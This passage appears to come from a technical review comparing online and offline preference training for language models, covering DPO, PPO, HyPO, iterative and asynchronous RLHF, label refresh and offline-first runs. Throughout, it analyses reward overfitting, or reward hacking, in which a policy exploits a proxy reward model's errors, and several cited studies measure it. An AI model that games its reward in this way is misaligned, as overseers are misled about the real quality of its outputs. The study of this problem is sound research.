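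The resulting agent was competitive. The table compares it with WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size that another group trained with online reinforcement learning. Scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly on the first attempt.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker, offline | WebExplorer, online |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 12.8 | 14.6 |
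| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Each agent leads on three benchmarks. But the two agents learned from different data, so the table compares their whole training recipes, not only online with offline training. Much of OffSeeker's ability came from imitation. It scored 47.6% on GAIA before DPO, which added 3.9 points there and 1.0 to 2.4 points on the other benchmarks.

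Zhou and colleagues also quote scores for other agents, which give a better idea of what online training adds because they compare the same model before and after. On BrowseComp-ZH, the 30-billion-parameter agent WebSailor-v2 rose from 28.3% to 44.1%, while DeepDive-9B slipped from 15.7% to 15.1%. Online training can therefore greatly improve an agent that has already learned by imitation, or fail to improve it at all.

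Offline training saves money, but less than it appears to, because the researchers counted its search cost as zero and left out the live web searches needed to record the sessions. Other teams can reuse those recordings, whereas each online run has to pay for its own searches. The case for offline training here rests on cost and reproducibility. The results provide little evidence about overfitting a reward model, since the final test measured whether answers were correct and no one compared a proxy reward with that measure.

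### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Gold measure | Online result | Offline result | What was not controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 11B preference model | Higher win rate at equal KL divergence and at the peak, on four datasets | Lower, with the same rise and fall | Tuning (offline sweep, fixed online settings); new prompts |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, open-ended requests | GPT-4 and GPT-4o as judges | 83.1% (DPO) and 75.2% (GRPO) on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 | 53.2% | KL divergence; number of different answers seen |
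| Lanchantin and colleagues, mathematics | Checked answers, Math500 | 58.7% (DPO) and 58.1% (GRPO) | 53.7% | KL divergence; reference policy updated only in the semi-online and online DPO runs |
| Ivison and colleagues | Average from 11 benchmarks | PPO 0.7 points higher on average | DPO 2.5 points higher on truthfulness | KL divergence; compute |
| Sun and colleagues, gold judge available | 340B reward model | 78.6% (8B), 85.7% (70B) | 70.2%, 77.1% with the same loss | KL divergence; length of training |
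| Sun and colleagues, learned reward model | 340B reward model | 57.3% (8B), 52.9% (70B) | 70.5%, 81.7% with DPO | Loss; KL divergence; length of training |
| Zhou and colleagues | Correct answers on six benchmarks | WebExplorer ahead on three | OffSeeker ahead on three | Training data; most of the training recipe |

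## Why fresh samples help although they add no new human judgements

Several of these comparisons gave online and offline training the same preference judgements, and online training usually did better. This is odd. As Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, passing data through a reward model can only lose information. Whatever the reward model knows about people's preferences comes from the comparisons and from the pretrained model it started as, and offline training has both. Fresh samples add nothing, because the reward model judges them and no person does. (A reward model trained on someone else's comparisons does bring in extra judgements, so the puzzle concerns only reward models trained on the same data as the offline policy.)

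### When the two methods should tie

Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions online and offline training arrive at the same policy. Suppose that the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy's implicit reward, β · log(π/π_ref). Both methods then fit the same comparisons with the same set of functions, so they find the same best reward. If π_DPO is the policy that DPO finds, this reward is β · log(π_DPO/π_ref), and the online stage maximises

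E[β · log(π_DPO(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −β · KL(π ‖ π_DPO)

The right-hand side is highest when π = π_DPO, so the sampling only recovers the policy that DPO reached directly. The proof assumes perfect optimisation and a policy class that contains the best solution. It does not depend on the number of comparisons or on which answers they cover.

The advantage of online training must therefore come from some way in which practice departs from these conditions. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* shows that the advantage remains after a careful attempt to remove other differences. The researchers trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used the DPO loss throughout. The reward model started from the same supervised model as the policy and learned from the same comparisons. It then ranked 25 summaries per prompt, and the policy trained on the best and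 the worst. The table gives win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the human comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| The same, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| DPO on the supervised model's summaries, ranked by the reward model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO on the DPO policy's summaries, ranked by the reward model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

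The runs in the second and fourth rows took the same number of training steps, so longer training cannot explain the gap of about 6 points between them. The paper calls the last two methods online DPO, but the policy generated all its summaries in one batch before each run. So at least this part of the advantage does not require sampling again as the policy changes.

### Coverage and the KL penalty

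*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) attributes the advantage of fresh samples to the KL penalty. Online training estimates this penalty on the policy's own answers, while DPO applies it only through its stored pairs.

Their analysis assumes that the reference policy wrote the stored answers, and it compares two conditions:

- Global coverage: π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C for every policy π, every prompt and every answer.
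- Local coverage: the same ratio is at most C_ε, but only for policies with KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ ε.

Global coverage means that the reference policy gives every possible answer a probability of at least 1/C. In the four-answer example, D had a probability of 1%, so C is 100. But a policy within 0.1 nats of the reference can make D only about 8 times as likely, so C_ε is about 8 for ε = 0.1.

These constants matter because training makes a reward accurate only on average over the stored answers. If a policy often produces answers that are rare in the data, the reward's error on those answers can be much larger. The shortfall from the best policy is guaranteed to be at most on the order of C · √(mean squared error of the reward).

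DPO needs the global constant. Suppose that the reference policy writes only two of three possible answers, and that DPO's implicit reward is too low by 0.1 for both. With β = 0.5, the trained policy gives those two answers a combined probability of e^(−0.2), or 82%, and gives the third answer the remaining 18%. The KL divergence is then infinite, even though the implicit reward is almost exact on the data. Xu and colleagues gave a similar example, but it relied on preferences of 100% to 0%. Song and colleagues prove that IPO can fail in the same way.

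Online training avoids this failure if the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R. The best policy must do at least as well on the objective as the reference policy, which pays no penalty. Therefore

β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ E_π[r] − E_π_ref[r] ≤ 2R

The policy stays within 2R/β nats, so local coverage is enough. This result depends on the limit R, because a reward model that gave the third answer an unlimited score would cause the same failure online. Song and colleagues justify the limit by noting that teams commonly clip or normalise rewards, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural bound. With the limit, the two methods no longer choose from the same set of rewards, so the equivalence proof does not apply.

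The guarantee can be very loose. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the policy may move up to 20 nats from the reference policy, enough to put all its probability on an answer that the reference policy would write once in 485 million samples. C_ε could therefore be at least 485 million. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a KL limit alone allows such ratios, and assume that C_ε is reasonably small. On that assumption, they present their result as a reason why online methods are less prone to reward hacking, contrary to the common view. Most of the PPO runs of Gao and colleagues had no KL penalty, so they do not contradict the theorem, but they show how much it relies on the policy staying close to the reference policy.

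### HyPO: fresh samples without any labels

Song and colleagues turned their explanation into a method called hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). Each step computes the DPO loss on a batch of stored pairs. The current policy then writes new answers, which serve only to estimate its KL divergence from the reference policy. The combined loss is

L_HyPO = L_DPO + λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. HyPO needs no reward model or value model. Because nothing scores the new answers, it tests whether fresh samples can help without even a reward model's judgement.

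They can. The table shows results for Reddit summaries, averaged over three runs and judged by GPT-4.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO reached a higher win rate than DPO while staying closer to the reference model. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 26.0% to 28.4%, and HyPO raised it to 30.7%. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. But HyPO's win rate on summaries was still lower than PPO's in earlier work with a similar set-up. Song and colleagues conclude that their theory may not explain the whole benefit of online training, and suggest that a separately learned reward may generalise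 better.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) show in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that coverage can also improve during training. Each update moves the policy closer to the best one, so its next answers are more informative. In their model, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of C · log(1/ε) comparisons online, but at least C/ε² offline in the worst case. For ε = 0.01, the factors multiplying C are 4.6 and 10,000. However, each fresh pair in their analysis gets a true preference label, so the result explains why fresh labels are valuable, but not why fresh samples help when the reward model is frozen.

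### What an offline dataset can guarantee

No dataset of ordinary size covers every possible text, so global coverage is a very demanding condition. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) requires less coverage because it compares the trained policy with a more modest benchmark, the policy that would minimise the offline loss on every possible pair, given unlimited labels. For DPO with Bradley–Terry preferences, this benchmark is the familiar optimum, π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β). The data then have to cover only the benchmark policy's answers.

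This positive result is compatible with the failure that Song and colleagues proved, because the two papers measure distance in opposite directions. Agarwal and colleagues bound KL(π_benchmark ‖ π), which is an average over the benchmark's answers, so it is not very sensitive to probability that the trained policy puts on other answers. In the example with three answers, this divergence is only 0.2 nats, while the divergence in the KL penalty is infinite. Agarwal and colleagues also exclude probabilities of exactly zero. Their bound guarantees that the policy will still often write good answers, but it gives much weaker protection against strange ones.

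The bound is better when the loss curves sharply around its minimum. IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, but DPO's logistic loss flattens as the gap between two answers widens. Agarwal and colleagues tested both on Reddit summaries with a 770-million-parameter T5 model. By the end of training, the average gap in log-probability ratios was about 73 with DPO and 4.7 with IPO, and the estimated curvature was 0.00066 with DPO and 2.0 with IPO. DPO's quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while IPO's stayed near its peak. So some of DPO's disadvantage against online methods may come from its loss rather than from the lack of fresh samples.

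### Judging may be easier than writing

The gap between HyPO and PPO suggests that the reward model also contributes. Swamy and colleagues propose that a reward model is easier to learn than a policy, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, while finding those factors from 8,051 takes a search.

Language models face a similar difference. A reward model scores a finished answer, but a policy has to choose each token with all the possible continuations in mind. In the ideal policy, the preference for a token depends on

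q = β · log E[exp(r(y)/β)]

where the average is over the ways in which the reference policy might complete the text after that token. DPO has to learn q, which mixes the reward with the reference policy's habits. The reward model only has to learn r.

If the reward r is simple, and if large neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, a modest number of comparisons may be enough to find it. The online stage then returns a policy that is optimal for a simple reward. Such policies are a small subset of all policies, whereas DPO searches the full set. Swamy and colleagues prove that, with perfect optimisation, two-stage training finds the policy in this subset that best fits the comparisons. Two-stage training can therefore help without new information, because training a reward model in effect adds the assumption that people's preferences follow a simple rule, which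 helps when it is true.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* provides some direct evidence. Its 1.4B reward model had a likelihood of 0.593 on held-out comparisons, compared with 0.526 for DPO's implicit reward, although both had the same starting point and data. A version of DPO without the reference policy reached 0.567, so the need to express a reward through token probabilities accounts for part of the difference.

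In a best-of-n test, a 1.4B reward model selected summaries from a 6.9B policy about as well as a 6.9B reward model did. This suggests that judging summaries takes a smaller network than writing them. But the test stopped at n = 25, which is a KL divergence of at most 2.3 nats from the policy. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models helped under much heavier optimisation, so the 1.4B model might have failed sooner than the 6.9B model if the test had gone further.

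The researchers also tried to remove the difference in difficulty, which should remove the online advantage. They did this in two ways:

- They limited summaries to two words, so that writing involved almost no planning. A round of training on fresh summaries then raised DPO's win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%.
- They replaced the quality judgement with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, in order, with a reference summary that the models could not see. Anything able to compute this score would have to know the reference summary, and could simply write it out. Fresh summaries changed DPO's score from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second pass over the stored pairs raised it to 0.358.

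Both results match the prediction, but they have other possible explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so the coverage explanation also predicts a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model could not see the reference summary, so it may have ranked fresh answers poorly.

### When the reward model or the policy is too limited

The equivalence proof assumes that the reward model and the policy are equally expressive. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, examine what happens when one or both cannot represent the right solution. Their paper, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, compares offline DPO with standard RLHF. With unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, the outcomes are:

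| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the optimum | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Tie |
| Yes | No | RLHF, or a tie |
| No | Yes | DPO, or a tie |
| No | No | Tie if both can represent the same rewards; otherwise either |

RLHF can reach a higher true reward than DPO, as a small example shows. Two good answers have a true reward of 1, a bad one has 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy is restricted so that it can make the bad answer less likely only by making one good answer more likely than the other. RLHF learns the correct reward, and with a small β it puts nearly all the probability on one of the good answers. DPO learns from comparisons in which people like the two good answers equally, so it keeps them equally likely, which leaves the bad answer at one third.

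Now suppose the policy is unrestricted, but the reward model has to score the bad answer halfway between the two good ones. Its best fit gives all three answers the same score, so RLHF leaves the policy unchanged, with a mean true reward of 0.67. DPO, the offline method, does better because it avoids the faulty reward model. It finds the best policy, which at β = 0.5 gives the bad answer a probability of 6% and has a mean true reward of 0.94.

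Shi and colleagues also analyse online DPO, but with true preference labels on its new answers. Even these labels do not always help. Online DPO reached the same poor solution as offline DPO in a numerical example with a restricted policy and rewards of 12, 12 and 0. When they changed the rewards to 24, 12 and 0, so that neither the reward model nor the policy could represent the right solution, online DPO beat both offline DPO and RLHF. New labels on the policy's current answers let the policy fit those answers more closely.

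The tests of the theory used GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, and a safety dataset. RLHF did better when half of the policy's layers were frozen, and DPO did better when only the last part of the reward model was trained. The DPO runs were online, so the results support the predictions about weak models but do not show that offline training would win. The models are also very small.

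### Why a sparse reward needs fewer comparisons

A reward model can have an advantage over a DPO policy even when both are expressive enough. In another example from Shi and colleagues, a model writes two tokens, and the part of the reward that depends on the first token involves only k of d possible features. A reward model can learn those few weights directly, but a DPO policy's choice of first token must also depend on what is likely to follow, which can involve all d features.

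Suppose that k of d features affect the reward. With n comparisons, the mean squared error of the reward is at most on the order of √(k · log d / n) for the reward model and at least on the order of d/n for DPO. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, then, ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 takes at most about 9,200 comparisons with a reward model and at least 100,000 with DPO.

The reward model's advantage in the formulas disappears at roughly a million comparisons, where both give an error of about 0.01. The proof also uses a training method that explicitly pushes unneeded weights towards zero, which ordinary reward-model training does not do. Still, in experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward, especially when there were few comparisons.

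### Where the explanations disagree

Coverage probably doesn't explain the whole gap between DPO and PPO. If it did, adding a KL penalty estimated on fresh samples should bring DPO level with PPO, but HyPO, which adds this penalty, closes only part of the gap. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also found an online advantage in its own runs, where the online and offline methods use the same regularisation, and it notes that SimPO, an offline method without a reference policy, does well on several benchmarks. Tang and colleagues' shuffled-data test also counts against coverage as a complete explanation.

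The simple-verifier explanation does not easily account for another result from the same paper. The researchers repeated their experiment with pairs written by the supervised model and labelled by GPT-4o. DPO on these pairs reached a win rate of 56.8%. Using a reward model to rank new answers from the supervised model raised this to only 58.8%, a gain of 2 points compared with 6.4 in the original experiment. The task and the models were the same, so the difference in difficulty between judging and writing answers should not have changed. Much of the original gain may therefore have been due to the source of the stored answers. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o replaced the human labellers and was also the final judge.

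Sampling from the improved policy made a much bigger difference. The win rate rose to 65.2% when the DPO policy wrote the new answers and the reward model ranked them. Coverage and the simple-verifier explanation can both account for this gain, and the experiment does not distinguish between them. Longer tasks would not easily do so either, because Swamy and colleagues expect a larger online advantage on tasks that require more planning, and longer answers also leave more of the possible texts uncovered.

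The explanations differ most clearly on whether offline training should ever beat online training. In Song and colleagues' analysis, the guarantee for online training is never worse than the one for DPO if both learn equally accurate rewards. Under the simple-verifier explanation, the two should roughly tie when judging is as hard as writing, though offline training may do slightly better because the reward model loses information. Only Shi and colleagues predict a clear offline advantage, which occurs when the reward model is too weak to represent what people want but the policy is not.

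That prediction fits the NVIDIA experiment by Sun and colleagues, in which offline DPO beat online training against a learned reward model. But a badly trained reward model would produce the same pattern as one that is too limited, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two.

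## Training between the two: refreshed samples, refreshed labels and offline-first runs

Many training runs are neither fully online nor fully offline. They differ in sample age and label age, which a team can control separately. Sample age is the number of updates between the policy that generated an answer and the policy being trained on it. Label age is how much the policy has changed since people or a judge model last compared its answers.

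| Method | Samples | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on a stored dataset | Old | Old |
| Iterative DPO with a frozen reward model | Recent | Old |
| PPO or GRPO with a frozen reward model | Fresh | Old |
| Online training with label refresh | Fresh | Fresh |

Old samples mainly slow learning, because they contain few of the answers the current policy should try next. Very old samples can also make training unstable. Old labels leave the reward model's errors uncorrected, and fresh samples may help the policy find those errors sooner.

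In the four-answer example, a small amount of optimisation followed by new labels would probably expose the overrating of D, the rare answer, before D dominated or did much harm. At β = 3, where the mean gold reward is still above its starting value, a set of 60 answers would include D at least once 91% of the time, compared with 45% for the reference policy.

### Training in rounds

Iterative DPO works in rounds. The current policy generates two or more answers to each prompt in a set, and a reward model ranks them. The trainer then makes several DPO updates on the resulting pairs, and the updated policy generates the answers for the next round. Longer rounds are simpler to run, but the later updates in each round use answers from an older version of the policy.

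In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how much training on older answers harms the policy. In each round, the policy generated enough answers for N updates. With N = 1, every answer came from the current policy. With N = 64, the last update in a round used answers from a policy 63 updates old, and the run of 256 updates had four rounds. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. A gold reward model with 6.7 billion parameters labelled the comparisons used to train a smaller proxy and scored the finished policies, so the experiment measured reward overfitting as well as speed.

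PPO did best with N = 1 and almost as well with N = 2, but its gold win rate dropped as N increased further. When the researchers plotted win rate against an estimate of KL divergence, the runs for all values of N fell on roughly the same curve. Stale samples slowed PPO's progress along this curve but barely changed the win rate it reached at a given KL divergence. A run with old samples may therefore show less overfitting only because its policy has moved less.

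Online DPO tolerated stale samples best and was the only method that still learned much at N = 64. PPO and RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO with no value model, deteriorated far more. Online DPO had the advantage of two answers per prompt instead of one, so the researchers also tried fine-tuning on the better of two answers. That method deteriorated too, which suggests that the contrast between a good and a bad answer matters more than the extra sample. The mild shuffling in Tang and colleagues' experiments also did little harm to a contrastive loss.

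Larger policies tolerated stale samples better. The 2.8-billion-parameter policy ended close to the best result even at N = 64, while results for the 410-million-parameter policy varied widely. With a larger reward model, policies reached the same win rate at a lower KL divergence but did not tolerate stale samples any better. This supports treating sample age and reward errors as separate problems.

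### Writing and training at the same time

Even when N = 1, training wastes a lot of computing time because the processors that generate answers sit idle while the others train, and the others sit idle during generation. A team could use the same processors and software for both jobs, but training software generates text slowly. In one test with a 7-billion-parameter model, a library designed for generation produced text 12 times as fast as a popular training library.

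Asynchronous training gives each job its own processors and runs both at once:

1. One group of processors writes a batch of answers with the current policy.
2. Meanwhile, the other group updates the policy on the previous batch.
3. The first group receives the new weights, and the cycle repeats.

Each answer is then one update old when the policy learns from it. On Reddit summaries, this delay had no visible effect on the final win rate or KL divergence. Noukhovitch and colleagues also compared the two arrangements on larger tasks, using online DPO:

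| Task and model | Source of reward | Synchronous score | Asynchronous score | Reduction in training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requests, Llama 3.1 8B | Learned reward model | 57.2% | 57.2% | 38% |
| School mathematics, Rho 1B | Checked answers | 52.2% | 52.6% | 41% |

The score for general requests is the win rate against human-written answers. GPT-4o judged these comparisons and had also supplied the labels for the reward model, so the test could not detect GPT-4o's own errors. The mathematics result is not evidence about overfitting a reward model because the reward came from checking the final answer.

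Two other ways of saving time made the policy drift further for a given win rate. When generation was the slow step, the researchers updated the policy two or three times on each batch, which gave the two smaller models a higher win rate for the same number of answers. When training was the slow step, they generated four answers per prompt and trained on the best and the worst. The policy then needed only half as many updates to reach the same win rate.

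Newer methods change the training objective so that it can use older answers. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) reports training at least four times as fast, and better results than online DPO and a variant of GRPO. Its tasks include learning from preferences as well as mathematics. The method stores old answers and samples recent or high-reward ones more often. With a learned reward, favouring high scores could make the policy train repeatedly on overrated answers.

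### When stale samples make training collapse

Longer delays can make training fail suddenly. A common correction for old answers gives each one an importance weight, w = π(y|x)/μ(y|x), where μ is the older policy that wrote it. This correction is exact on average, but an answer's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small changes compound. If every token in a 500-token answer becomes 1% more likely, the answer's weight rises to about 145.

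A few heavily weighted answers can then dominate an update. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, track this with the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

If a batch of 64 answers has 63 with weight 1 and one with weight 20, its effective sample size is about 15. In a run that trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems using answers 10 updates old, the effective sample size collapsed first. The gap between the current policy and the policy that generated the answers then grew sharply, and both the training reward and the accuracy on new problems dropped.

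The VCPO method therefore reduces the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the effective sample size. If the effective sample size falls to a quarter of its normal value, the learning rate halves. VCPO also subtracts a baseline from the rewards, chosen to minimise the noise in the update. On a task in which a model used tools over many turns, a version that trained on answers up to two updates old matched the best accuracy of synchronous training in about 42 hours instead of 105.

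The learning rate matters because the gap between the policy being trained and the copy that writes its samples depends on the size of the updates as well as their number. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters with various learning rates η and refreshed that copy every S updates. All runs with S · η up to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ stayed stable, and all runs in the main grid with S · η of at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ collapsed. Doubling the interval therefore calls for roughly halving the learning rate.

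A lower learning rate can also just delay the failure. With S = 32, the run at η = 10⁻⁶ collapsed after 32 updates and the run at 10⁻⁷ after 320. At 8 × 10⁻⁸, the 3B model was still stable after about 1,400 updates. Among the runs that collapsed, η times the number of updates before collapse was always 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. This match is less exact than it looks, because the researchers could date a collapse only to the nearest renewal of the writing copy, and they ran most settings once. An experiment with Qwen3-8B showed the same inverse relationship, with a constant twice as large.

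These experiments used answers that a program could check, so they do not measure how far a policy overfits a learned reward. When stale samples make training collapse, the training reward plummets, whereas it usually keeps rising when a policy overfits. A team that watches only its training reward could therefore easily miss overfitting.

### Getting more from old labels

The covariate shift described earlier makes a frozen reward model less reliable as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tries to correct for this without new answers or judgements. It retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, but gives more weight to those between answers that the current policy would be likely to write:

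w = [π(y_w|x) · π(y_l|x)] / [π_ref(y_w|x) · π_ref(y_l|x)]

In the four-answer example, when the policy has reached β = 1, a comparison of B with C counts about seven times as much as one of A with B. This weighting helps if the reward model is too simple to fit every comparison, but it doesn't help with D if no stored comparison includes D.

The full method first trains the policy with PPO on 100,000 samples. It then retrains the reward model with the new weights, resets PPO's value model and makes the current policy the reference for the KL penalty. The researchers tested the method on Reddit summaries, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. The table shows win rates against the reference summaries.

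| Model | DPO | Ordinary PPO or GRPO | Corrected reward model, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |

The corrected method had the highest win rate for every model. Ordinary online training did worse than DPO with the two larger Pythia models, although each of those results comes from a single run. In a separate test that varied the amount of preference data, offline methods did better with few comparisons and online methods with many.

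It is less clear that the reweighting caused the improvement. Exact weights would vary enormously, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001. A comparison that should count e¹⁰⁰ times as much as another then counts only about 1.1 times as much, so the retrained reward model learned from comparisons that were weighted almost equally.

Moving the reference policy seems to have mattered more. In an ablation with Pythia 1B, ordinary PPO had a win rate of 59.6%, and moving the reference while keeping the original reward model raised it to 67.5%. The complete method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Reweighting and retraining therefore added between 1 and 4 points, but these were single runs, and results in this experiment typically varied by 2 or 3 points between random seeds. The ablation also doesn't test retraining the reward model with equal weights, which might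 help by itself because a policy that has exploited one reward model's quirks may not be able to exploit another's.

Moving the reference is risky with old labels because it allows much more optimisation. If both stages use the same reward, the second multiplies the first stage's ideal policy by exp(r/β) again, which is equivalent to one stage with half the β. In the four-answer example, two stages with β = 1 would lower the mean gold reward to −2.73, the value for β = 0.5. When the researchers weakened the KL penalty in ordinary PPO, its gold score improved but still fell short of the full method's, so the policy's extra freedom to move does not explain the whole gain.

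### Collecting new labels during training

A more direct remedy for old labels is to judge the policy's new answers. Guo, Zhang and colleagues proposed an early automated version in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024). At each step, the policy writes two answers, another language model chooses the better one, and the policy learns from that choice with a loss such as DPO. This avoids the need for a separate reward model to extrapolate from the reference policy's answers to the new ones. However, the judge has its own biases, and querying it again does not remove them.

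*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes an online method that updates a reward model and a policy together as new judgements arrive. For each prompt, the method samples 16 answers from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and asks a rater to compare two of them. After each batch of 64 prompts, it updates the reward model, then uses the new scores to update the policy.

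Their main baseline collects all its comparisons from the starting policy, trains a reward model and then optimises the policy against it. They call this "offline RLHF", but the policy still learns from newly sampled answers, so in the terms used here it is online training with old labels. Using this baseline therefore tests the effect of refreshing labels more directly than using DPO on a stored dataset would. An intermediate version, which collects new comparisons after every 400 batches (25,600 judgements) and retrains both models from their starting points, also beat the baseline.

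The most efficient version chooses which answers to compare. It adds 100 pairs of small networks to the reward model, and each pair produces its own estimate. The system then picks the two answers whose likely winner these estimates disagree on most. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. Comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would have given the reward model almost no new information, so the system chose to compare "positive" with "Neutral."

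With fewer than 20,000 judgements, this version matched the baseline's result with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million judgements would match a billion under the baseline, a 1,000-fold reduction. That prediction comes from fitted curves and extends the baseline's curve to 5,000 times the largest amount of data they tested, so the tenfold reduction is much better supported.

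These comparisons replaced human raters with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Its choices were random, with exactly the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, whereas people may be inconsistent in other ways. The same reward model also judged the final policies, so any bias it had was counted as quality. The experiment shows that new labels can greatly reduce the amount of data needed when the source of the labels is trustworthy, but not how large the reduction would be with human raters.

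Fresh labels also did not guarantee stable training. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online algorithms "tank" after some number of batches, meaning that their win rate drops sharply. Stopping earlier or lowering the learning rate avoided the drop but gave worse results than their solution, which they call an affirmative nudge. Normally, the update for an answer is proportional to p − ½, where p is the estimated probability that it beats the other answer. The nudge adds a small positive number ε:

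signal = p − ½ + ε

If p is 0.7, the two answers normally receive signals of +0.2 and −0.2. With an illustrative ε of 0.05, they receive +0.25 and −0.15. The update still favours the better answer, but now raises it more than it lowers the worse one.

The paper does not establish why the earlier methods failed. Old labels were probably not the cause, because the reward model was trained on new judgements throughout. The nudge used to fix them suggests a problem similar to likelihood displacement in DPO, where a loss that only contrasts two answers can make both less likely. If so, label refresh and the nudge address separate failures, and a team may need both.

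The reward model was useful even with a constant supply of new labels. Updating the policy directly from the judgements, without a reward model, improved on the baseline but did much worse than the full online method. This fits the earlier evidence that a separate reward model can learn more from the same comparisons than a policy can.

### Offline training as preparation for online training

Many teams train offline first and then continue online. This saves computing time, because the policy can learn the basics from stored answers before it has to generate its own. However, the offline model with the best score can be a poor starting point for the online stage.

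Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned models on correct solutions to logic puzzles using a range of offline losses, then gave all the models the same GRPO training. The ranking changed considerably. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the best offline result came from a loss that trains only on tokens to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability. After GRPO, that model had the worst result, below the one that started from ordinary fine-tuning.

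Their explanation is that a larger model wrote the stored solutions, and the smaller model may be unable to continue them in the same way. Suppose a solution begins with a clever step, and the larger model completes it correctly 72% of the time. If the smaller model would write that continuation only 2% of the time, learning the first step may lead it to start solutions it usually can't finish. This problem appears during online training, when the model has to finish its own answers.

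The researchers' method, PEAR, gives less weight to such steps. The weight of a token depends on how likely the rest of the stored answer is under the model in training, compared with the model that wrote it:

G_t = γ^(T−t) · Π_{j>t} [π(y_j | x, y_<j) / μ(y_j | x, y_<j)]

Here T is the answer's length, and γ is slightly below 1 to reduce the noise from long continuations. In the example, the first step would get a weight of about 0.02/0.72, or 0.03, before PEAR limits extreme weights. The weight needs to account for the continuation, since weighting each token by its own ratio alone led to a lower average mathematics score after GRPO than ordinary fine-tuning did for three of four model sizes.

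PEAR raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after GRPO by 4 to 6 points for three of the four models in the main comparison. For the fourth, a small model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy rose from 14% to 39%. The researchers attribute this larger gain to a greater mismatch between the model and the stored solutions. The 14% baseline was also unusually low, so part of the gain may come from avoiding damage that ordinary fine-tuning did to this model.

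The main experiments again used checkable answers. They show that offline accuracy poorly predicts how much a model will gain from online training, but not which starting points lead to less overfitting of a learned reward.

### Can cautious offline training make overfitting worse?

A team that worries about overfitting might choose a high β for the offline stage, so that the online stage starts closer to the reference policy and to the kind of answers the reward model was trained on. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that this can backfire. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of β, then trained each version online against the average score of three small reward models. The gold reward was accuracy on school mathematics problems.

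To measure reward hacking, they divided the proxy reward and the gold reward by their starting values and subtracted one from the other. A positive gap means that the proxy grew more than the gold reward. They then added up the positive gaps over the run:

| β in the DPO stage | Total positive gap |
|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 |

The total rises with β, as the title suggests, but three values are very little evidence. If β had no effect, the three results would still fall in this order one time in six, so the reported significance level of below 5% is not justified. The paper also reports no repeated runs.

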